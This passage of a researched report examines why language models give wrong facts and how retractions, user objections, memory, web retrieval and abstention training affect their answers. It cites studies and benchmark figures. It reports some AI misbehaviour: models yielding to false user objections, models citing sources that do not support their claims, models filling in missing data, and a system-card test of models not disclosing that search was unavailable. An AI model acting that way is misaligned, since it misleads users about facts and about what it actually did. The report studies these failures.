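*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this with ten open models of 4 to 32 billion weights. In the simplest task, the model had to choose a candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scored 7, B scored 9 and C scored 5, and B had priority. The models correctly chose B. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. B was still the right choice because it had the highest score.

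Before the withdrawal, the models were always right. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. Many models seem to have treated the loss of one reason as a sign that the conclusion was wrong. In some of their written reasoning, they left out the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two.

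Results varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B kept the right answer in 91.1% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 17.1%. Writing a short reason before the second answer raised the average from 46.7% to 74.5%. The models also abandoned many justified answers in two tests of logical reasoning. But they don't change their answers every time someone withdraws a statement. In a task about keeping track of changing situations, they were right 64.5% of the time when the answer should have stayed the same and 56.4% of the time when it should have changed.

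Park and colleagues then tested additional instructions on five of the models. Across four tasks, asking the models to review the remaining evidence improved accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the answer should have stayed the same. Asking them to verify their previous answer improved accuracy by only 0.8 points in those cases, and lowered it by 1.7 points when the answer should have changed. Asking a model to double-check its answer therefore helps little, even when the context contains all the necessary evidence.

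Fine-tuning the models on each task worked much better, with average gains of 31.5 to 53.2 points when the answer should have stayed the same. Models trained only on the candidate task improved by 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other tasks. They may have learned to handle a certain kind of exercise more than to reconsider evidence in general.

### When the user says the answer is wrong

These tasks had fixed rules and a clear right answer. A user who just says "that is wrong" gives the model less information and may be mistaken. In tests by Huang and colleagues, models often abandoned a correct fact from the prompt after repeated objections.

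*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues that found models trained on human feedback especially prone to this kind of sycophancy. The problem also arises in medicine. Mass General Brigham reported on *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study by Chen and colleagues, under a headline about models putting helpfulness before accuracy.

A chatbot is sometimes right to give way when a user objects to its answer. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and users object to half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. It receives 14 objections, and 10 of them are justified, so an objection is a good reason for doubt. If users instead object to 20% of its right answers, it receives 26 objections, and only 10 are justified. The user's words may be the same in both cases. An instruction to "stand by your answers" would help with the second group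 of users and make things worse with the first.

A correction that comes with a reason is easier for the model to assess. For example, "She married Horacio Coppola in 1935" gives the model a name and date to compare with what it has stored. If the correction is right, the model can use it for the rest of the conversation even if its weights don't contain the fact.

### What remains after the conversation

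A correction in a chat changes only the context. The chatbot may reply that it will remember that Stern married Coppola, but a new conversation starts from the original probabilities unless the developer retrains the model.

Even within the conversation, a correction only adds text after the error, so "Walter Peterhans" stays in the context and can still influence later answers. Editing the original message or starting a new conversation removes the error, provided the user doesn't repeat it.

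Some chatbots have a memory that stores notes about a user and adds relevant ones to the context of later conversations. A stored note that Stern married Coppola could correct the answer every time that user asks. The note is still a change to the input. It doesn't help other users, and it stops working if the user deletes it or the program fails to retrieve it.

Memory can also preserve statements that are no longer true. Myakala and colleagues point out that finding an old statement doesn't show whether the user still believes it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on histories of 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. The models that adapted most to the user were poor at resisting unfounded shifts of opinion, while those that kept closest to the facts missed genuine changes of mind.

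That study was about users' opinions, but a stored factual correction carries a similar risk. If a user wrongly insists that Stern married Peterhans and the chatbot saves this as a note, it may repeat the error to that user months later, even if it would have named Coppola without the note.

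## Giving the model documents or web search when it answers

A saved note helps only one user, but a chatbot with web search can look for a page about Stern whenever anyone asks. A developer can supply private documents in much the same way. Hicks and colleagues wrote in 2024 that connecting a chatbot to a database or search engine "doesn't work very well". That is no longer true for short factual questions, although long answers with citations still contain many errors.

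### From the question to a cited answer

In the simplest form of retrieval, a program turns the user's question into a query, ranks passages by how well they match it, and places the best few in the model's context. The model then writes an answer and, if told to, cites a source for each claim.

Many search programs do the ranking with an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If *q* is the list for the query and *d* the list for a passage, the usual score is

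similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

where |*q*| is the length of *q* pictured as an arrow. As with ROME's keys, 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

In a simplified example, each list has two numbers, one for how much the text concerns Walter Peterhans and one for how much it concerns marriage. A passage about Stern's photography lessons is (1, 0), and a passage about her wedding to Coppola is (0, 1). The query "Grete Stern husband" might be (0, 1), which ranks the wedding passage first. But a model that is already likely to answer "Peterhans" might search for "Grete Stern Walter Peterhans wedding". If that query is (0.8, 0.6), the lessons passage scores 0.8 and the wedding passage 0.6, so the model's mistake has moved the right passage below the wrong one.

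In agentic search, the model reads the first results and decides whether to search again. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a program like this to check other models' citations. The program collects five candidate sources at a time, and a language model judges whether they settle the claim. If they don't, the model writes a better query, for up to five rounds. In each round the program usually opens no more than two web pages and one PDF, and an embedding model selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A second search can make up for a bad first query, but only if the model detects that the first results were inadequate.

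| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | The model answers from memory | It names Peterhans without looking |
| Writing the query | The query contains a false assumption | "Grete Stern Walter Peterhans wedding" |
| Finding and ranking pages | The right page is missing, or a worse one ranks above it | A page about the Bauhaus comes first |
| Placing text in the context | The program leaves out the sentence that matters | It keeps the paragraph on Stern's training and drops the one on 1935 |
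| Writing the answer | The model misreads the text or adds to it | It takes Stern's brother Walter for her husband |
| Citing | The model cites a real page that doesn't support the claim | It cites the Archive for a detail it made up |

The decision to search matters most for names the model has only partly learned. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and some about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to guess, rather than decline to answer, when the item was real. A model that chooses when to search could make the same misjudgement and answer from memory when it should look something up.

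Sometimes the search tool fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how often a model's final message doesn't disclose that search was unavailable for a task that would normally need it. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions it normally uses to discourage such behaviour. A user who reads one of these replies may think the model has looked something up when it hasn't.

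### The right page and a wrong answer

Suppose someone asks when Stern and Coppola divorced. The model searches for "Grete Stern Horacio Coppola divorce", and the Archive's page is the first result. The program adds a passage from that page to the context. The passage states that the couple married in 1935 and separated in 1941, but the model replies that they divorced in 1941 and links to the Archive.

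The query was sensible, the page is reliable and the link works, but the couple divorced later, and the passage doesn't include the date. The question required a year, and 1941 was the only year in the passage that came close to fitting. A user who opens the page to check might see "1941" beside Coppola's name and be satisfied.

Fan and colleagues give a real case of the same kind. A model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, for the claim that the test's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the model had its details right, but the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

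### The same model with and without search

To measure what search adds, we need the same model to answer the same questions with and without it. Google's FACTS benchmark tests memory and search on different questions, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure the benefit. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also advises scepticism because Google made the benchmark and its own model came first.

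SimpleQA allows a better comparison. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), the version that reasons before answering got about 55% of the questions right and about 40% wrong without web access, and declined the rest. With web search, it got 95.1% right, according to Fan and colleagues. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% to at most 5%. SimpleQA's creators estimated that about 3% of its reference answers are faulty, so little room for improvement remains. By comparison, the training on facts in *AFCS* added about three percentage points.

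These are questions like "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with one short answer that doesn't change. HalluHard is much harder, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. Fan and colleagues' checking program then looks for each cited source and reads it to see whether it supports the claim. For programming, a language model with web search looks for invented software packages and functions, and a single one fails the whole reply.

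The table gives the failure rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
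| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate and cut GPT's by a little under a third. GPT's failure rate on law and Claude's on programming rose slightly, but with at most 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming replies per model, differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

Search may have helped less on the legal questions because their answers can't be looked up directly. In one question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and a witness will testify that the mechanic talked the night before about going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The model has to decide whether the court can hear this testimony. A search can find the rule on hearsay, but the model still has to apply it correctly to the mechanic's case.

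### What the citations get wrong

Fan and colleagues count a claim as a failure if the model gets the reference wrong or if the source doesn't support the claim. On research papers, search eliminated most of the faulty references, cutting their rate from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT. The rate of unsupported content fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT. So with search on, at least three-quarters of Claude's failed claims and seven-eighths of GPT's cited a real source correctly, but the source didn't support them.

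Part of the reason is that the models often hadn't read the source. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. A model that sees only a title and a few lines of a search result can cite the right paper and guess its contents. GPT cited papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias. Fan and colleagues think this difference probably explains why Claude's claims had better support.

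These failure rates include true claims whose cited sources don't support them. For example, if a model gives Stern's correct year of birth but cites a page that doesn't mention it, HalluHard counts a failure. The models without search had to cite sources from memory, which is especially difficult. Search therefore improves their scores partly by giving them something to cite, and the improvement in the accuracy of their claims may be larger or smaller than the change in scores. The checking program also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators about unsupported content 87.9% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

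In the subjects that required citations, failures became more common as the conversation went on. Earlier errors stay in the context, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply turned up again later. In programming, failures became less common, probably because the requests narrowed from building something to fixing one part of it.

Newer models have replaced both models in the table. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on questions from conversations in which users had reported an error. The best models of late 2026 probably have lower error rates than HalluHard reports, but they may well still cite real sources that don't support their claims.

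### Legal research and news

The best-known early test of retrieval in professional use is *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (preprint 2024; *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025). They tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which draw on large collections of cases and statutes, on about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools' hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. One tool was asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had joined the majority, but the tool answered as if she had dissented and added other false details.

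These results were damaging at the time because LexisNexis had advertised citations free of hallucinations. But they only cover tools from 2024, and they don't isolate the effect of retrieval, since the commercial tools differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

News is a harder test of the sources, because the facts change and the first reports may be wrong. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This figure includes missing context and opinion presented as fact, so it is not an error rate, though headlines often treated it as one. The journalists found serious problems with sourcing in 31% of the answers and major problems with accuracy in 20%, which is still high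 for products that could search the web.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But some gave outdated rules or figures as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A chatbot can make that second mistake even when it is using an accurate page, if the page is about England and the user lives in Scotland.

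In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims spreading online, before and after it published accurate articles about them. Several chatbots gave misinformation both times.

So a published correction fixes the input only if the chatbot searches, finds the fact check among many copies of the rumour, and uses it. This is harder when the rumour is new, because it can fill hundreds of pages before anybody writes a correction. A program that ranks pages by similarity to the user's question may well put the rumour above the fact check, since the user has probably phrased the question in the rumour's terms.

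### When memory and the document disagree

A document may contain a different answer from the one a model has learned. Making the model always follow the document, or never follow it, would be a mistake.

Suppose a model's memory gives Coppola a probability of 0.80 as Stern's husband and Peterhans 0.15, and the model then finds a page that names Peterhans. If pages like this one name the true husband 95% of the time, and name Peterhans by mistake 2.5% of the time, we can weigh the two answers by multiplying:

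Peterhans: 0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 0.143

Coppola: 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.020

Peterhans is now about seven times as likely as Coppola, so the model should switch to Peterhans, which is wrong. If its memory had instead given Coppola 0.99 and Peterhans 0.005, the same calculation would leave Coppola about five times as likely as Peterhans, and the model should keep its answer. Even a model that weighs evidence perfectly will sometimes let a bad document replace a right answer. We can ask only that it defer to the document more readily when its memory is weak and when the document is plausible.

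In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a relevant document in which they had altered the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. The models often replaced a correct answer with the altered one, and the most susceptible model did so more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to adopt an altered answer the further it was from the truth, and more likely to adopt it if they were less confident in their original answer.

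This is reassuring only about documents with absurd errors. The model might not accept a drug dose ten times the true figure, but it probably would accept one that is 20% too high. Ordinary mistakes in real documents tend to be subtle like this.

Whether a model accepts a document also depends on what other documents it is given. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that models readily accepted a coherent document that contradicted what they had learned. But when the context contained evidence for both answers, they tended to favour the one they had learned. This could be a serious weakness when the learned answer is out of date. If a search returns a recent page naming the new office-holder and an old page naming the previous one, the model may keep its old answer.

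The same tendency can lead a model to reject true but surprising news. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes an automated news filter that picked out a real announcement from Anthropic about a standard for AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. A language model then checked the item and dismissed it as probably invented, partly because a detail about resetting a quantum computer's laser in 6 seconds instead of 150 seemed too odd. Opening the announcement confirmed that the item was real. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates a limit of using a model's memory to check documents. A true report of something new and a made-up one can look equally unfamiliar to a model whose training ended months earlier.

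Text can displace a model's right answer without containing any evidence. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers kept disputing models' correct answers about climate change. All fifteen models eventually accepted something false, though according to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026), this doesn't mean every model changed every answer. A chatbot that has found a correct answer on a good web page may also abandon it if the user keeps disputing it.

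### When the documents don't contain the answer

Retrieval can also make a model answer wrongly more often, when the retrieved text is relevant but doesn't contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. The large models it tested usually answered well from sufficient context, but with insufficient context they often gave wrong answers when they should have declined. Google's small model Gemma answered 10.2% of the questions wrongly with no documents, mostly declining to answer, and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The extra text seems to have led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

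In September 2026, researchers at Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace where AI agents buy and sell services, isolated this error in *Calling the AI bluff*. They tested whether programs that extract information from web pages invent what they can't find, using pairs of pages that differed in one row. One page in each pair had the requested item, such as a product's current price, and the other didn't. Both contained a decoy, such as the old price in "Was $493.00".

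When the requested item was missing, 16 language models filled it in 70.7% of the time. Telling them to leave missing items blank and not guess cut this to 20.2%. Across 36 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol filled in 30 missing items without the instruction and 6 with it, while Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 to 1. The marketplace ran each model only once, and these scores cover only pages where the item was missing, so a program that left everything blank would have scored perfectly. Still, the size of the drop suggests that the models could often tell the old price from the current one and gave the old one anyway because the task seemed to require a price.

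The separation date in the Stern example is this kind of decoy. Given the same instruction, the model might have replied that the page gives a date for the separation but not for the divorce.

Current models do much better when nothing in the document resembles the answer. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) asks 204 questions about a figure that isn't in a long document, and scores models on not making up evidence for it. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100%, though that setup may have given it an advantage over models that read the document once.

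### Errors of the source and errors of the model

When a chatbot with search gives a wrong answer, a developer can often find out why by adding a passage known to be accurate and complete to the context by hand, then asking the same model the same question again.

If the answer is right once a good passage is in the context, the fault was in the source or the search. You can usually find out which by opening the page the chatbot originally used. If the chatbot copied "Copolla" from the Bauhaus page, the source was wrong. The search was at fault if it never found the Archive's page, and correcting the Bauhaus page would not have helped. If the answer is still wrong, the model misread the passage, added to it, or relied on its own memory instead.

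Few errors of this last kind remain when the answer is a single short fact. A model that gets at least 95% of SimpleQA right while searching the open web, which includes bad pages, must be reading most of the good pages correctly. Longer answers are harder partly because they contain more claims. If a model reads its sources correctly 98% of the time and writes a biography with 20 independent claims, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

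Errors of reasoning would also remain even if the sources were accurate and complete. The model would still have to work out how the hearsay rule applies to the mechanic's case, and a list of rules for all four UK nations helps only if the model asks or works out where the user lives.

A second model, or the same one in a fresh conversation, can catch some of the remaining errors by comparing each sentence of a draft with the passage it cites. It should flag a claim that a couple divorced in 1941 if the cited page says only that they separated that year. Fan and colleagues' program checks finished answers this way, and a chatbot could run the same check before the user sees anything. Since that program disagreed with human annotators on about one claim in eight, it would let some unsupported claims through and delete some supported ones. It would also accept the misspelling "Copolla", because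 the cited page contains it.

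## Training the model to say when it does not know

A chatbot can name a husband for Grete Stern even when a search finds nothing about her marriage, and most of the tests developers use to compare models reward such guesses. Kalai and colleagues think this scoring is the main reason models keep guessing after fine-tuning when they don't know the answer. They propose changing how the tests are scored, without changing the model's stored facts or its inputs.

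### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 60% sure that Stern married Horacio Coppola, naming him scores 0.6 points on average, and abstaining scores 0. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so abstaining never improves a model's average score on these tests.

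Kalai and colleagues looked at ten well-known tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and it may well rate an admission of ignorance below a passable reply with made-up details. The researchers doubt that another hallucination test would help much, because as long as the prominent tests score this way, a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

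They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, *t*, and that a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence *c* is greater than the threshold *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The model that is 60% sure can now expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for naming Coppola.

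| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score for answering, ordinary test | Expected score for answering, *t* = 0.75 | Score for abstaining, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Under the new rule, the model gives up some right answers to avoid wrong ones. On 100 questions where the model is 60% sure, abstaining avoids 40 wrong answers and loses 60 right ones. Abstaining scores better than answering at a threshold of 75% but worse at 50%, where answering would earn an average of 0.2 points per question. Someone checking a drug dose would want a higher threshold than someone playing a pub quiz, so Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the question. Otherwise, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does could each score best under some penalty, and developers would never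 agree on which penalty to use.

The rule does not cover partial answers. "Sometime in autumn" is a true and fairly useful reply to the question about Kalai's birthday, but it isn't the right date, a wrong date or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Using the score as a reward

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train a model on such a score. The model answers each training question several times, and a program scores the replies against a known answer. Training then makes replies that scored above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

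*TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model writes eight replies about Stern's husband, six naming the wrong man and two saying "I don't know". Under ordinary scoring, all eight get 0, so the model learns nothing from this question. With *TruthRL*'s rewards, the average is −0.75, so the abstentions score 0.75 above average and the wrong names 0.25 below. Training therefore makes the model more likely to abstain on questions like this one. If one reply had correctly named Coppola, training would have favoured it most.

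The rewards are hard to set correctly. *KARL* (2026) found that rewarding only right answers made models more accurate but eliminated abstention, so they stated many falsehoods. Fixed three-way rewards could cause the opposite problem. Early in training, most of a small Llama model's attempts at hard questions were wrong, so abstaining usually earned more than the average reward. The model learned to abstain before it had found answers it could have given, and its accuracy stalled or fell. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on school competition mathematics, the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls how much accuracy a model trades for fewer errors.

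*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a Qwen3 model to express uncertainty instead of giving wrong answers. The training also penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour, which discouraged it from declining every question. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its total number of right answers fell by less than 15%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it declined 27.5%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

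If the model had abstained at random, its accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered would have stayed at about 22%. Its accuracy was about 40%, so it had some basis for choosing which questions to answer. But a user still had more reason to doubt an answer than to trust it, because out of every 100 questions the model got about 27 wrong and only 18 right.

### One model for every threshold

Training with a fixed penalty gives the model a single risk tolerance. Kalai and colleagues' proposal requires a model that adjusts to whatever confidence threshold the prompt sets, which Moon's small models mostly failed to do. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt to train models to do this also failed.

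The usual training method divides each reply's distance from the average score by the spread of scores in its group. Suppose four of eight replies are wrong and four are abstentions. At a threshold of 50%, wrong answers score −1 and abstentions 0, so each reply lies 0.5 from the average and the spread is also 0.5. At 90%, wrong answers score −9 and abstentions 0, so the distance and the spread are both 4.5. After the division, wrong answers get −1 and abstentions +1 in both cases, so the threshold has no effect on the training signal. It keeps some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

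He and colleagues left out the division. The huge penalties at high thresholds could then outweigh everything else, so they multiplied all the rewards by (1 − *t*)ᵇ and raised *b* gradually from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a right answer received 1 − *t* and a wrong one received −*t*, so no penalty exceeded 1. This scaling doesn't change whether answering is better than abstaining, because it multiplies every reward for a question by the same positive number.

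The researchers trained models with 4 and 30 billion weights on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematical. Each prompt included a randomly chosen threshold. The table gives rough results for the smaller model, calculated from its average abstention rate and accuracy across eight tests.

| Threshold in the prompt | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 26 | 19 |
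| 90% | 41 | 10 | 49 |

With the stricter threshold, the model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and about 14 fewer right ones. It was right on 81% of the questions it still answered, short of the 90% requested. The training did little harm to its accuracy when it was told to answer everything, with 57.4% right compared with 58.2% for the same model trained only to be right.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of question. On competition mathematics, wrong answers fell much faster than right ones as the threshold rose. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, the larger model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the threshold by an average of 36.8 percentage points, compared with 37.2 points for the model trained only to be right. It abstained more and so made fewer errors, but the answers it gave were about as unreliable as before. On another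 test of recall, training cut the shortfall from 26.5 to 20.9 points.

He et al. point out that errors on tests like SimpleQA more often come from missing facts, which leaves fewer solvable questions to pick out. The larger model got only 8.3% right when it had to answer. Another reason may be that a model can notice a contradiction while working through a calculation, but a wrong name is hard to tell from a right one. The training worked mostly on mathematics and did worst on the factual errors this report is about.

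A related method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence *c* with each answer and rewards it by

*y* − (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.24 if it claims 95%, so honesty about its confidence pays best. A separate program can then hide any answer below the user's threshold. He and colleagues found that this worked about as well as their own method in several comparisons, and it had the same trouble with SimpleQA.

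### How often current models bluff

The most useful public figures come from AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well models recall facts and recognize gaps in their knowledge. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind it, has since removed questions that had become too easy.

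Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy, which is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, and a "hallucination rate" with an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, so correct answers don't affect it.

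Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79% at its maximum reasoning effort, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale implies, Fable got about 12% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) gives the rate as 4.2% and indicates that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which is enough to compare the two models.

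| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | About 12 | About 9 | About 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | At least 45 | At most 2.3 | At most 53 | 4.2% |

The model that answers the most questions correctly also gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on more than half of the rest. Voss writes that Gemini hallucinates "4.2% of the time", a common misreading that treats the rate as a share of all answers, when it is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Gemini answered at most 2.3% of all the questions wrongly. Misreading Fable's rate in the same way would be a much larger error, since it would turn 12 wrong answers per hundred questions into 57.

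The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 50%. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a perfect rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

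Which of the two leaders is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If Gemini got exactly 45% right, Kalai and colleagues' rule would put Fable ahead by 43 points to 38 per hundred questions at a confidence threshold of 75%. At 90%, Gemini would lead by 24 to −29. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Fable, which might abstain more if the prompt stated the penalty.

Test-makers have started to do part of what Kalai and colleagues asked. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the firm's main index, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%. The 5% gives developers some reason to train models to abstain, although the same index gives another 10% to a test that rewards only right answers.

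### Reasoning effort and change over time

Many models can now spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. In Artificial Analysis' tests, raising Fable's effort from "high" to "max" increased its accuracy from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, which implies about one fewer wrong answer per hundred questions. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.5's accuracy as 56% at high effort and 57% at the next level up.

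These gains are much smaller than those Calderon and colleagues found when they compared thinking with answering immediately. Presumably, once a model has recalled what it can, more thinking helps little.

PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a hallucination rate of 44% on SimpleQA, while its successors o3 and o4-mini had rates of 51% and 79%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, which some observers blamed for the increase, because these are different models, and o4-mini is a small one that probably stores fewer facts. The finding in *KARL* suggests that if developers taught these models to reason by rewarding only right answers, they may also have taught them not to abstain. OpenAI said at the time that it needed more research to understand the cause.

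Later OpenAI figures, reported by Aigazine, aren't comparable with SimpleQA scores because they cover prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. About 1.1% of claims were incorrect for the reasoning version of GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The shares of replies with at least one major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. GPT-5.1 therefore did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, while GPT-5.2 did better than either, though about one in seventeen of its replies still contained a major error even with fewer than 1% of its claims incorrect.

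The trend is clearer over a full year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its benchmark in November 2025, the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones, for net scores just above zero. Anthropic's models led because they were less likely to answer when they did not know, while those of OpenAI and xAI did well through higher accuracy. A year later the best net score is 67, on a version without the easiest questions, and Anthropic's leading model ranks where it does because of its accuracy.

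In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) checked how long such weaknesses last by rerunning the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if the fitted trend left a fifth or less of the original effect. Of the findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

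The finding that language models often invent references is among those that are now out of date. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. Models still invent details in niche subjects and fail on reversed questions and two-step questions, but less than they used to.

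This pattern fits Kalai and Vempala's theory, which predicts errors about rarely mentioned facts but not invented titles. Queen and Zou's results don't show how much of the improvement came from abstaining and how much from knowing more. Queen and Zou also list as expired the habit of abandoning right answers when challenged, although in the climate study persistent users could still wear down all fifteen models.

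### Whether this supports the Glasgow argument

Hicks, Humphries and Slater could claim some of this as support. Like them, Kalai and colleagues compare language models to bluffing students, and they agree that these errors are unlike human hallucinations. The students in Kalai and colleagues' comparison bluff because a blank answer earns nothing. If bluffing is the problem, it makes sense to stop rewarding it, which doesn't require correcting a fact or supplying a document.

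But the success of this repair counts against their premise that developers design models to be convincing. *TruthRL* rewards a model for true answers and penalizes it for false ones, regardless of how convincing they sound. By their own account of function, such a model's function includes answering correctly and admitting when it can't.

They might reply that a model trained this way avoids errors only because errors lose points. That is true, as it is of a candidate in an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers. But soft bullshit doesn't depend on the speaker's motives. A model that is more likely to answer when it is more likely to be right is at least not indifferent to truth in the way that their student is.

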